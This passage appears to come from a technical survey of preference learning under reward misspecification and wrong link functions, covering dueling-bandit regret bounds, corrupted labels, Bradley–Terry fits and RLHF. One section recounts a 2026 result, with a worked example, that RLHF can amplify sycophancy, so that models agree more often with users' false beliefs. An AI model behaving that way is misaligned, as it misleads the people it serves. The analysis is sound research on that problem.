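The new part adds ε√d per round and does not contain κ. This is the same order as the guarantee for observed rewards, and the needle problem shows that comparisons can't remove the √d factor in general. So if there were only the leading term, a learner that chose its comparisons would avoid the extra amplification caused by the flat parts of the curve.

The lower-order term changes as well. In GINOP's proof it is κ times the width times d², so widening the set adds a cost of order

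κd² · ε²T.

This term grows in proportion to T, so it is no longer of lower order. It is smaller than ε√d·T only if ε is below about 1/(κd^1.5), which is about 0.0006 with 10 features and κ = 57. At ε = 0.05, the ε√d term is 0.16 per round, but the κ term is about 14, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 4. SI-CDB has the same problem, because its bound on the number of large-error rounds also contains κ times the width.

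A small calculation shows that the returning κ is not just a loose step in the proof, at least for GINOP. Suppose two responses have true rewards 4 and −4, and the class contains two functions, the correct one and one that exaggerates the rewards to 8.25 and −8.25. The learner starts with enough past comparisons to make the correct function its log-loss fit. The good response paired with itself scores 8. The good response paired with the bad one has a fitted total of 0, but the two functions' estimates of its reward gap differ by 8.5, so this pair scores 8.5 and GINOP chooses it. Each such comparison has an average regret of 4.

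The learner stops making the useless comparison only when the exaggerating function leaves the plausible set. That function's excess log-loss is only about 0.0025 per comparison, because both functions predict that the good response will almost always win. If the learner has widened the set for ε = 0.05, the allowance is 0.00125 per round, so the learner makes the useless comparison in about half of all rounds. The average loss is about 2 per round, or 40 times the assumed ε, even though both functions agree on which response is better.

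SI-CDB would not make this mistake from the same starting point. Its target is the good response, and an opposing response gets a bonus only from functions that raise its reward relative to the target's. The exaggerating function lowers the bad response's reward and so gives it no bonus. SI-CDB therefore compares the good response with itself and incurs no regret. The example shows a weakness in GINOP's rule after widening, but does not show that every learner must incur the factor κ.

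Some steps of a full proof look manageable. The inequality that controls random noise compares each function with the true preferences, so it does not need the true reward to be in the class. Replacing the true reward with the best function in GINOP's regret argument adds at most 2ε per round. The proof would also have to relate log-loss to reward errors without using the flattest slope on the whole curve. A lemma by Abeille and colleagues, which *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates, helps with this. It implies that a gap error of size e has an excess log-loss of at least

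σ′(u) · e²/(2 + e),

where u is the true gap. The slope in this expression belongs to the pair in question, and κ is not involved.

The proof would then need a version of the eluder dimension centered on the best function in the class instead of the true reward. These two functions differ by up to 2ε on each gap, and the learner's choice of pairs can make the differences add up. For linear rewards, the usual matrix arguments should handle this with an extra term of order ε√d. For general classes, there is no ready-made argument.

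The hardest step is to show that saturated comparisons stay rare when the plausible set grows with T. The log-loss helps somewhat. If a function rates a bad response nearly as good as the best one, it predicts a near-tie, and the log-loss penalizes it heavily once the learner compares the two and the bad response almost certainly loses. Only functions that also predict a large gap can stay in the set after many saturated comparisons, and these functions give the learner no good reason to choose the bad response. A selection rule that ignores disagreements among such functions might keep κ from amplifying the misspecification, but this remains a conjecture. The learner would also have to know ε to widen the set by the right amount, or adapt to it, as Foster and colleagues' method does for observed rewards.

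## What do bounds for corrupted preference labels say about misspecification?

Theorems about corrupted preference labels give a loose upper bound on the loss that misspecification can cause for a learner that chooses its comparisons. In these theorems, an adversary alters some of the labels, and the loss grows with the number altered. A reward error of ε has a similar effect to altering at most about εT/2 labels in T comparisons. Substituting that number gives a loss of order κdε per round, while the guarantee for observed rewards is of order ε√d. The extra √d and at least part of the κ arise because the theorems allow for an adversary.

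### From a reward error to a number of altered labels

As before, let g be a function in the reward class that is within ε of the true reward on every response, so its reward gaps are off by at most 2ε. Since the slope of the link is at most 1/4, the winning probabilities for a true gap u and a predicted gap v differ by at most

|σ(u) − σ(v)| ≤ ¼ · 2ε = ε/2.

We can count the altered labels by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each comparison and letting the first response win if the number is below its winning probability. If we use the same number to generate a label from the true reward and another from g, the labels differ only when the number falls between the two winning probabilities, which happens at most a fraction ε/2 of the time. Real preferences are therefore preferences generated by g, with at most εT/2 labels altered on average. With ε = 0.05 and 100,000 comparisons,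 that average is at most 2,500 labels, and the actual count will rarely exceed 2,600.

For a learner that tolerates C altered labels, we can thus treat g as the true reward and people's real preferences as the corrupted version. The theorem then bounds the learner's regret under g, and measuring regret under the true reward instead raises the average per round by at most 2ε. So every upper bound for altered labels gives an upper bound for misspecification. This is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

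Lower bounds do not carry over in the same way. An adversary can hide which response is better by falsifying labels. Under misspecification, the labels still follow the true preference probabilities and only the learner's class is wrong, so a learner that ignored its class and compared every pair often enough would find the best response. An adversary can also target the comparisons that matter most, whereas misspecification is fixed in advance and shifts the probability for a given pair by the same amount every time.

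### Limiting the influence of each label

Di, He and Gu, in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study rewards that are linear in d known features. An adversary sees the chosen pair and the true label, and can flip up to C labels in total.

A flipped label does most damage when the learner knows little about the pair, because few other labels contradict it. Their algorithm therefore fits the rewards by a weighted log-loss, in which comparison i has weight

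min(1, α/Uᵢ).

Uᵢ measures how poorly earlier comparisons had explored the difference between the two responses' features. The weight limits the shift in the estimate from any single label to α, in a norm that accounts for past exploration, so C flips can shift it by at most αC. The learner sets α in proportion to √d/C, which keeps the total shift about as large as the effect of ordinary noise. It then picks pairs by much the same rule as GINOP.

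Caution slows the learning of unfamiliar directions, and the rounds with reduced weights add a term proportional to C. The regret is of order d√T/κ + dC/κ in Di, He and Gu's notation, where κ is the smallest slope. With κ as the largest inverse slope, as elsewhere here, the bound becomes

κd√T + κdC.

Substituting C = εT/2 gives a misspecification term of κdε/2 per round, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 10 features and rewards between −2 and 2, κ is about 57 and this term is about 90 times ε√d. Di, He and Gu add the shortfalls of both responses, so the total shortfall per round is at most 8. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.03.

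The algorithm also needs to know C, and when C is unknown, Di, He and Gu suggest tolerating about √T flips, which does not worsen the order of the regret on clean data. But their theorem gives no guarantee once T passes 4/ε² (1,600 rounds at ε = 0.05), because misspecification alters a fixed share of the labels and the number altered, εT/2, then exceeds √T.

For the logistic link (which they call the sigmoid), they give a second algorithm that estimates the slope separately for each comparison. If B bounds the length of the weight vector, its regret is of order

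dB^1.5·√T + κdBC + d²B²(κ² + Bκ).

The first term no longer contains κ, which is also true of the bounds for GINOP and SI-CDB, but κ still multiplies C. Di, He and Gu explain that this is because the adversary can wait for comparisons on the flat part of the curve and flip those labels. Under misspecification, C grows in proportion to T, so the κdBC term eventually dominates the bound, and removing κ from the √T term makes little difference.

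### Why the matching lower bound does not apply

Di, He and Gu also prove that regret of order κ(d√T + dC) is unavoidable for some link functions. To prove the part that depends on C, they use d actions, each with its own feature. One action has reward 1/4 and the others have reward 0. The link is linear, with winning probability 1/2 + u for a reward difference of u, so the good action should win 75% of its comparisons with the others. The adversary replaces the outcomes of the first C comparisons involving the good action with fair coin tosses.

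After Cd/4 rounds the learner has made Cd/2 choices, so at most half of the actions can have appeared C times. If the good action is not one of these, the data so far are all fair coin tosses. The learner therefore loses an amount of order dC before it can find the good action.

Each action in this example has its own feature, so any set of rewards is exactly linear and ε is zero. Reward misspecification therefore could not produce the example. The relevant lower bound for misspecification still comes from the needle problem and has a factor of √d.

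The κ in the lower bound comes from rescaling the rewards. Di, He and Gu multiply all rewards by κ and divide the linear link's slope by κ, which leaves the feedback unchanged and multiplies the regret by κ. The resulting link has slope 1/κ everywhere, including at a tie, so the construction does not describe the logistic curve. The same rescaling would also multiply ε by κ. With slope 1/κ, a reward error of ε alters at most 2εT/κ labels, and substituting that number for C in κdC gives 2dεT, so κ cancels for this link.

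### The extra √d comes from the adversary

Results for observed rewards explain the difference between d and √d. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring corruption when rewards are linear in d features. The strong measure, C, adds up the corruption of the actions the learner chose. The weak measure, C∞, adds up the largest corruption of any action in each round, chosen or not. The unavoidable regret from corruption is of order dC under the strong measure and √d·C∞ under the weak one, and algorithms achieve both rates up to logarithmic factors.

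An adversary can hide a good action by corrupting its reward only when the learner tries it. Under the strong measure, only those rounds add to the total corruption, so a small budget can keep the action hidden for a long time. Under the weak measure, the total grows in every round while the action stays hidden. A fixed reward error resembles the weak-measure case because it is always present, even on actions the learner never tries. Both measures are at most εT for such an error, so Liu and colleagues' weak-measure result gives ε√d·T, the same order as Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee.

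Bounds for preference labels still contain the larger factor. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) adds labels that arrive late and features that the learner sees only after choosing. The corruption term in its upper bound is again dC, and a lower bound for the case without late features contains the same term. As in Di, He and Gu, the corruption budget counts only labels that the adversary alters. Without corruption, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' GINOP already matches the d√T lower bound for linear rewards, so the gap is only in the corruption term.

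Corruption bounds can be more useful when the reward error is smaller for better actions. Liu and colleagues study errors that are at most a fraction ρ of an action's shortfall from the best. They show that any corruption-robust algorithm can handle such errors if ρ is small enough, because a learner that makes better choices also encounters less corruption. They prove this for observed rewards, but a short derivation extends it to preferences. If the shortfalls of the two actions in a round add up to s, the error in their reward gap is at most ρs, so the label is altered with probability at most ρs/4. The expected number of altered labels is therefore at most ρ/4 times the total regret. With this limit and a tolerance of about √T, Di, He and Gu's bound gives regret of order κd√T, provided ρ is below about 1/(κd). Average regret then goes to zero as T grows, even though the reward class is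 wrong. This condition on ρ is strict. With 10 features and κ = 57, ρ must be below about 0.002.

### How much of the κ is slack

The other factor, κ, arises in a simpler problem. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) studies a learner that picks one action at a time and observes a reward whose average is a known function of a linear score. An adversary may change the observed rewards by a total of up to C. As here, κ is the largest inverse slope of the function. The corruption term is of order d(1 + κ)C in the paper's upper bound on regret, but dC in its lower bound.

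Kim and colleagues give an example with two actions and yes-or-no rewards in which their own algorithm loses an amount of order κC. One action succeeds half the time and the other only about once in κ tries. By erasing C successes, the adversary can make the bad action fail every time for about κC rounds. On the flat part of the curve, even a long run of failures gives little information about the exact score, so the learner's confidence set still contains scores at which the bad action is better. Because the algorithm is optimistic, it keeps trying that action. Kim and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor κ.

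In preference data, the rare successes correspond to upsets. At a reward gap of 5, about 100 of 15,000 comparisons are upsets, and an adversary can flip all of them, which makes the estimated gap infinite. A reward error of 0.05 on each response changes the gap by at most 0.1, which would reduce the number of upsets only to about 91.

The table shows how many labels such an error can alter at different gaps.

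| Reward gap | Upsets per 10,000 comparisons | Labels altered by ε = 0.05 (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,192 | 109 |
| 5 | 67 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

(At a gap of 0 neither response is worse, so the table counts the losses of one of them.) The conversion C = εT/2 uses the first row for every comparison, whereas κ describes the damage that an altered label can do at the largest gap. An adversary allowed 250 flips can combine the two by making all of them on saturated comparisons. A reward error can't do this, because it alters few labels where the link is flat.

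A rough calculation for linear rewards suggests how much of the κ remains. In an unweighted log-loss fit, a gap error of 2ε pushes the estimate by about 2ε times the slope of the link at that pair. If past comparisons are also weighted by their slopes, all these pushes together can shift the estimate by at most

2ε · √(sum of the slopes) ≤ ε√T.

If all comparisons have similar slopes, the loss is of order ε√d per round, with no factor of κ, whether the link is steep or flat. The worst case is a mixture in which near-ties cause the shift and the resulting loss occurs on saturated comparisons. This can multiply the loss by up to about √κ (about 7.5 for κ = 57), the same factor as for a log-loss fit on fixed data. This estimate is heuristic because it uses the slopes at the true gaps and ignores how the learner's choices depend on its errors.

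### Small errors inside the link

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) adds the corruption inside the link function, where a reward error would also enter. A person who should prefer the first response with probability σ(u) instead prefers it with probability σ(u + c). The size of c in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ now lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly people's judgments improve. Misspecification resembles the case ρ = 1, where the errors never fade and the size of c is at most 2ε.

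Regret provably grows at least as fast as d·max(√T, T^ρ), even when rewards are linear and the learner knows ρ. Small shifts in probability can therefore do lasting damage without reversing a clear preference. At ρ = 1, the bound grows in proportion to T.

The factor of d in this bound is doubtful. Cheng and colleagues derive it from a problem with observed rewards, but Foster and colleagues' guarantee for observed linear rewards implies that errors of this size add only about √d·T^ρ to the regret when ρ is above one half. The growth with T is more certain. The result applies to a problem comparable to misspecification but not identical to it, because the people in this model misreport the reward used to measure regret. The lower bound also uses a linear link, so it cannot show the effect of curvature.

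### A budget for deviations in probability

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures errors directly in winning probabilities. In each of K episodes, the learner produces a sequence of actions, and M sources, such as human annotators or other models, compare it with the output of a fixed reference policy. Each source's winning probability may differ from the ideal one, but a budget ω limits the sum of these differences over all episodes for each source separately.

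Misspecification fits this definition without any random numbers, since each probability differs from that of g by at most ε/2, and so ω is at most εK/2. If the learner knows how its actions affect later states and rewards are linear in d features, the regret of Shi and colleagues' algorithm is of order

d√(K/M) + dω.

The second term becomes dε/2 per episode. Adding sources reduces only the first term, because all sources share the same reward error. With ε = 0.05, the misspecification term exceeds the first after about 1,600 episodes with one source, or about 160 with ten.

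Their lower bound is of order max(√(K/M), ω), with no factor of d on ω. In the construction for the ω term, one of two actions should beat the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source chooses its labels by a fair coin toss. The learner therefore picks the wrong action about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total. These sources err by a constant amount, as a misspecified model does, unlike the adversary in Di, He and Gu's construction. But the sources' labels are false, and the loss is no larger than the errors, so the bound does not establish amplification for either misspecification or false labels.

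Neither bound contains κ, mainly because Shi and colleagues also measure regret in winning probabilities. In the example with responses a, b and c, suppose the reference policy always produces c. Choosing b instead of a lowers the reward by 0.4 but the probability of beating the reference by only 0.0033. With 10 features and ε = 0.05, the misspecification term is 0.25 per episode, so the bound is far too loose to rule out that the learner always chooses b. Converting the bound to reward units would bring back a factor of up to κ. For general reward classes, curvature may also affect the bound in its original units, because an eluder dimension replaces d.

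## What happens when the true link is not logistic?

If people's choices do not follow the logistic curve, a learner that assumes they do misjudges the sizes of the reward gaps, and more data will not correct the error. This error acts like reward misspecification, so optimization can amplify it even when the reward class contains the true reward. The learner still ranks the responses correctly if every response has its own free reward parameter and the data compare every pair equally often. Both conclusions are short derivations from published results.

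### From link error to reward error

Let G be the true link, so the first response wins with probability G(u) at a reward gap of u. A learner that assumes the logistic link converts that probability to log-odds and takes the result for the gap. With unlimited comparisons of one pair, it arrives at an apparent gap of

h(u) = σ⁻¹(G(u)) = log( G(u) / (1 − G(u)) ).

Suppose x is better than y by u, and y is better than z by v. A reward function can match all three apparent gaps only if

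h(u + v) = h(u) + h(v).

If this holds for all gaps, multiplying a gap by any positive rational number multiplies the apparent gap by the same number. Since h is increasing, it must then be a straight line, h(u) = su, for some scale factor s. So G(u) = σ(su), which is the logistic link with a different unit of reward. For any other link, there is some set of three responses whose preferences no reward function fits exactly.

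Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if and only if the odds that one response beats another equal the ratio of two positive scores, one for each response. They also show that this condition holds automatically if a developer draws the winners from one generator and the losers independently from another. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the winners' generator to its probability under the losers' generator. This reward describes the generators, and it reflects human judgment only if the developer built them to do so.

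For any other link, the error depends on how far h deviates from a straight line. If the learner compares every response with one fixed reference, a response that is better than the reference by u has an apparent reward of h(u), while its true reward, rescaled by s, is su. Let η be the largest value of |h(u) − su| over the gaps in the data, with s chosen to minimize it. A learner whose class contains the true reward then has a reward misspecification of up to η. If the class is also wrong by ε, the error on a gap can reach η + 2sε.

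When the data compare arbitrary pairs, the error is a property of the pair rather than of either response. The earlier upper bound for log-loss fits relies only on errors in the gaps, so it still applies to the apparent gaps, with η in place of 2ε. The consistency theory in *Mind the Gap* (2026) also has an approximation-error term, which is zero if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward class contains the true reward.

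### A link that stretches gaps and one that compresses them

The probit link describes judges whose noise is Gaussian. Scaled to match the logistic slope of 1/4 at a tie, it is G(u) = Φ(0.627u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its winning probabilities stay within two percentage points of the logistic ones at every gap. In a second alternative, logistic judges answer 10% of comparisons by tossing a coin, so G(u) = 0.9σ(u) + 0.05.

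| True reward gap | Apparent gap, probit link | Apparent gap, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 5.09 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 2.94 |

Suppose x is better than y by 2, and y is better than z by 2. If the true link is probit, the Bradley–Terry estimate of each gap is 2.14, so the two gaps add up to 4.28, but comparing x with z directly gives 5.09. If some answers are random instead, the two gaps add up to 3.36 and the direct comparison gives 2.65.

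The two links cause errors in opposite directions because they produce different upset rates at large gaps. The normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic, so upsets at large gaps are rarer than the logistic model predicts, and the learner overestimates those gaps. Random answers keep the upset rate above 5% however bad the worse response is, so the gap the learner infers can never exceed log 19, or about 2.94.

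For gaps of up to 4, η is about 0.27 under the probit link (s = 1.21) and 0.24 with random answers (s = 0.72). For gaps of up to 10, η rises to about 2.8 and 1.1, respectively. The error almost disappears near a tie because, for a smooth symmetric link, it grows with the cube of the gap. At a gap of 0.4, the probit link departs from its straight line by only 0.001.

A chain of near-ties therefore reduces the error from a wrong link, in addition to needing fewer comparisons when the link is correct. In the earlier chain of ten steps across a gap of 10, the apparent gaps add up to 10.2 under the probit link and 8.9 with random answers. Both are much closer to the true gap than the estimate from a direct comparison.

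### When the ranking survives

Suppose every response has its own free reward and every pair appears equally often. At the minimum of the average log-loss, the derivative with respect to each fitted reward r̂ᵢ is zero, which means that

Σ σ(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ) = Σ G(r*ᵢ − r*ⱼ),

where both sums run over all the other responses j. The left side is the number of wins that the fit predicts for response i in one round of comparisons, and the right side is its true expected number.

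We add 1/2 to both sides to include a comparison of each response with itself. The left side is then f(r̂ᵢ), where f(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − r̂ⱼ) and the sum runs over all responses. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, the fit ranks the responses by win rate. The right side is likewise an increasing function of the true reward r*ᵢ, so the fitted order matches the true order for any symmetric, increasing link.

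The argument still works when some responses appear more often than others, if both responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution. Sampling two answers from one language model meets this condition. Each opponent is then weighted by its probability. The learned scores also preserve the order of the true rewards if the learner fits all the log-odds by equally weighted least squares, as in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. With every pair included, a response's score is then its average log-odds against the others, which increases with its true reward.

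A learner that only has to pick the best response needs only the correct ranking of responses. Language model training usually also penalizes movement away from a starting model, so the result also depends on how far apart the rewards are. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a small amount of training makes responses that agree with a user's false belief more common if those responses have a higher average reward under the starting model than responses that correct the belief.

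Suppose the correcting response has reward 0, while 90% of the agreeing responses have reward 1 and the other 10% have reward −10. The agreeing responses have an average reward of −0.1, so light training on the true reward would reduce agreement. If judges answer 10% of comparisons at random, and the data compare each agreeing response only with the correcting one, the agreeing responses have apparent rewards of 0.89 and −2.94. Their average is +0.50, so training increases agreement even though the learner has ranked every response correctly.

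### How uneven data and restricted classes reverse the ranking

With uneven data, the fit can rank responses wrongly even when each response has its own free reward parameter. Suppose the data compare a with a poor response z, b with an intermediate response m, and m with z, but never a with b. These three comparisons form no loop, so the log-loss fit matches each apparent reward gap exactly. Let the true rewards be 0 for z, 2.2 for m, 4 for a and 4.4 for b. Under the probit link, a appears to be 5.09 above z, while the apparent gaps from z to m and from m to b put b only 4.78 above z. The learner therefore picks a and loses 0.4 in true reward every round.

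Random answers favor a response linked to z by a chain of comparisons with small reward gaps over one compared with z directly across a large gap. Suppose z has reward 0, m has 1.8, b has 3.6 and a has 4. The learner's estimates of the gaps from z to m and from m to b add up to 3.06, while it estimates the single gap from z to a as 2.65. It therefore picks b and again loses 0.4 in reward. When m's reward is halfway between those of z and b, the learner can pick b even if b's reward is up to 0.94 lower than a's.

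A restricted reward class can cause the same reversal even when the data compare every pair equally often. Suppose rewards are exactly linear in two features. Response z has neither feature, p has one unit of the first, and a has one unit of the second. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and the data compare all three pairs. If the true link is probit, the log-loss fit predicts rewards of 1.04 for p and 4.64 for a, so it ranks all three responses correctly. But an untested response with 4.4 units of the first feature has a true reward of 4.4 and a predicted reward of 4.56. The learner chooses a over this response and loses 0.4 in true reward, because it learned the first feature's weight partly from a small reward gap and the second's only from large ones.

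With d features, the error can grow by a factor of √d. Suppose rewards are linear in 100 features, and the learner has one test response per feature, with that feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. It compares each test response with a reference response whose reward and features are all 0. Half of the test responses have reward 4 and half have reward 2, so under the probit link the fitted weights are 5.09 and 2.14. Compared with 1.21 times the true weights, the larger weights are too high and the smaller ones too low, each by 0.27.

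The learner must now choose between two new responses:

- One has 0.1 of each high-reward feature and −0.1 of each low-reward feature. Its true reward is 10 and its predicted reward is about 14.8.
- The other has 0.137 of each low-reward feature and nothing else. Its true reward is 13.7 and its predicted reward is about 14.7.

The learner picks the response worth 10 and loses 3.7. The 100 small errors all raise the prediction for that response, and they add up to 2.7, or √100 times η. The reward class is perfect in this example, and the two links never differ by more than two percentage points.

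This loss applies to a learner that assumes the link is logistic, so it is not a lower bound for every learner. In the needle problem, reward errors could hide any one of a million actions. A link error cannot single out an action because it depends only on the reward gap, and it is nearly zero at that problem's gaps of 0 and 0.15. A learner can also detect a link error by checking whether the log-odds of A over B and of B over C sum to the log-odds of A over C.

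A wrong link should do less harm to learners that choose their own comparisons, because they mostly compare good responses with one another. Their link errors shrink as their regret does, like the errors Liu and colleagues studied, which are proportional to an action's shortfall. But the guarantee derived earlier for such errors holds only when they are a tiny fraction of the shortfall, whereas the probit link, matched to the logistic link at a tie, is off by 27% at a gap of 4. These learners plausibly avoid lasting losses from a wrong link, but no published theorem shows it.

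### Preferences that no link can explain

A different link cannot repair every failure of the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d, of which a and b agree with the user's false belief and c and d correct it. The data draw both responses in each comparison from the same distribution, so the fitted rewards again follow the weighted win rates:

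| Response | Type | Share of draws | Weighted win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | agrees | 10% | 0.432 | −0.274 |
| b | agrees | 50% | 0.506 | 0.024 |
| c | corrects | 30% | 0.536 | 0.145 |
| d | corrects | 10% | 0.431 | −0.281 |

On average, across all comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response, the log-odds favor agreement by 0.316, but the fitted rewards favor correction by 0.066. The difference comes mainly from one pair, in which response b beats d 98% of the time. That pair's log-odds are 3.89, but its win rate is only 0.48 above 0.5. Overall, agreeing responses win 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones.

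The preferences also form a cycle: b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. An increasing link would require b to have a higher reward than d, d than c, and c than b. As *Mind the Gap* notes, no reward function can capture such preferences perfectly. The example therefore has no true reward for judging whether the log-odds or the fit gives the right answer, and no method that only replaces the link can solve this problem.

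Shapira and colleagues also bound how far the fit can depart from the average log-odds. If the model misses the winning probabilities of mixed pairs by m on average, and all those probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

fitted average gap ≥ average log-odds − m/(δ(1 − δ)).

The factor 1/(δ(1 − δ)) is the curvature factor κ for that range of probabilities. In the four-response example, κ is 51 and m is about 0.17, so the bound allows a shift of 8.8, far more than the 0.316 in question. When some comparisons are saturated, even a modest misfit in probabilities can therefore leave the sign of the reward difference undetermined.

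### Learning from the direction of a preference alone

If the link is unknown but increasing, the response that wins more often is still the better one. *Sign-SZPO* uses this fact to train a policy. At each step, the learner makes a small random change to the policy's parameters and samples behavior from the old and new policies. Judges compare N pairs of samples, and a majority vote decides whether the learner moves the parameters in the direction of the change or the opposite direction. The method never converts a winning rate into a reward gap, so it needs no formula for the link. It also fits no reward model, so the only restriction is on the class of policies.

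The guarantee says that the slope of the average reward, as a function of the policy's parameters, becomes small. For a policy with d parameters, after T steps in tasks of length H, its expected size is at most of order

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√G′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ),

up to logarithms. The link enters only through its slope at a tie, because the method compares two nearly identical policies, and κ does not appear.

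The last term, ε_D, arises because even a perfect vote can favor the policy with the lower average reward when judges see only samples. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 0 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The second has twice the average reward, but logistic judges who see one sample from each prefer it only 34% of the time. In the theory, judges therefore compare the average rewards of batches of D samples, which makes ε_D at most of order H/√D. People may not be able to judge large batches reliably.

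The method also needs a smooth, symmetric link with a positive slope at a tie, and new comparisons at every step. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, since the learner may have reached a local optimum.

The tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and averaged results over 50 random seeds. Each method started from the same policy, trained to imitate an expert. The simulated judges followed either a logistic link or a linear one, in which the winning probability rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. Sign-SZPO was compared with four other methods, three of which assumed the logistic link even when the judges followed the linear one. Of these three, ZPG makes the same kind of random changes as Sign-SZPO but inverts the assumed link to estimate the size of each improvement, online DPO updates the policy directly from preferences, and RM+PPO first trains a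 reward model. The fourth method, an evolution strategy, assumes no link and keeps whichever policy wins.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| RM+PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
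| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points of final reward on each robot, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. ZPG still did far better than the remaining methods. According to the paper, a wrong link distorts the size of each estimated improvement but not its sign, so ZPG moves in the right direction with badly chosen step lengths.

The comparison overstates the effect of the wrong link alone. The evolution strategy assumes no link function, yet it lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear judges were also less sensitive near a tie, with a slope two-thirds that of the logistic judges on HalfCheetah and four-fifths on Hopper, so some of the losses may come from noisier answers. A cleaner test would give both kinds of judge the same slope at a tie.

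### Estimating the link along with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the sizes of the gaps by learning the link from the data. The starting point is training that maximizes reward within a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from a reference policy. When Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that distance, the best policy π* satisfies

r*(response) = β · log( π*(response) / π_ref(response) ) + a constant for the prompt,

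for some positive β. Each candidate policy therefore implies a reward gap for every pair of responses, up to the unit β. DPO passes this implied gap through the logistic link. Kallus leaves the link open and lets the data determine its shape.

One version of the method fits the best increasing curve to the observed preferences for each candidate policy, then chooses the policy with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this version converges to the best policy but doesn't give a rate. The best-fitting curve can make the objective rough and hard to optimize, so a second version estimates the winning probability with a smooth regression on the implied gap. A third treats the task as a ranking problem. Kallus gives convergence rates for the second and third versions.

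A flexible link cannot make every reward function fit the preferences, because the reward gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If two reward functions both explain the preferences, each through its own link, then an increasing curve maps the gaps of one to the gaps of the other. Both sets of gaps must add up in this way, so the curve must be a straight line, and the two reward functions differ only in their unit and in a constant for each prompt. The limit on movement from the reference policy then fixes the unit.

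The argument requires at least three responses per prompt, and the data must include suitable triples across the whole range of gaps and cover the responses that the reference policy produces. Most importantly, the main guarantees assume that the policy class contains the best policy, which corresponds to zero reward misspecification. If it doesn't, the fitted link could absorb part of the reward error and make that error harder to notice, although this is a heuristic concern, not a theorem. Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and with the language model Qwen3 on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The experiments illustrate the predicted robustness to a wrong link, and Kallus presents them as proofs of concept.

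### Does any deviation raise the data requirement to n²/γ²?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes a much stronger claim about wrong preference models. Let γ be the largest difference between a true winning probability and the one given by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, and let Δ be the smallest reward gap. According to the thesis, ordering n items takes about n·log(n)/Δ² comparisons when γ is zero, but at least on the order of n²/γ² as soon as γ is positive.

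This bound cannot be the number of comparisons needed to handle a deviation of size γ, because it grows as γ shrinks. With 500 items and ignoring constants, it is about 25 million comparisons at γ = 0.1 and about a quadrillion at γ = 0.000016, the threshold the thesis gives for one 500-item example. Guo describes the bound as holding against the worst case within a distance γ of the Bradley–Terry model. But everything within 0.000016 of the model is also within 0.1 of it, so a learner that can handle the larger deviation can handle the smaller one with the same data.

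The formula does describe a different problem, in which the better of two items wins with probability 1/2 + γ and only direct comparisons between them are informative. Detecting the better item takes on the order of 1/γ² comparisons of that pair. If the learner draws pairs uniformly at random, only about 2 in n² draws produce the right pair, so it needs on the order of n²/γ² draws in total. In this reading, γ is the margin the learner has to detect, so it is unsurprising that a smaller γ requires more data. The thesis's construction for its matching upper bound fits this reading, since it compares every pair about log(n)/γ² times. Putting all n items in order is also harder than what a reward learner usually has to do, which is to find a good response.

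The thesis's simulations support the growth with n but not the full formula, n²/γ². Under misspecification, going from 100 to 500 items multiplied the number of comparisons by about 25, which matches growth in n². But at n = 100, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 increased the number of comparisons from 1,847 to only 15,329, whereas n²/γ² is 100 million.

A direct calculation shows that larger deviations from the logistic link make the better response harder to identify. If two neighboring responses differ by 0.4, the better one wins 59.9% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A deviation of 0.05 could reduce this to 54.9%, and a learner that uses only comparisons of that pair would then need about four times as many. A deviation of 0.1 could make the worse response win more often, and then no amount of data on that pair would reveal the better one. Random answers have a much smaller effect,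 since a 10% rate multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a near-tie by only 1/0.9², or 1.23.

Guo also concludes that random answers at a rate γ shift DPO's implied reward gaps by an amount of order γ. This is correct for small γ, but the constant can be as large as κ/2. At γ = 0.1 and a true gap of 4, the apparent gap is 2.65, an error of 1.35, or more than 13 times γ.

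## Which reward errors does comparison remove or make harmless?

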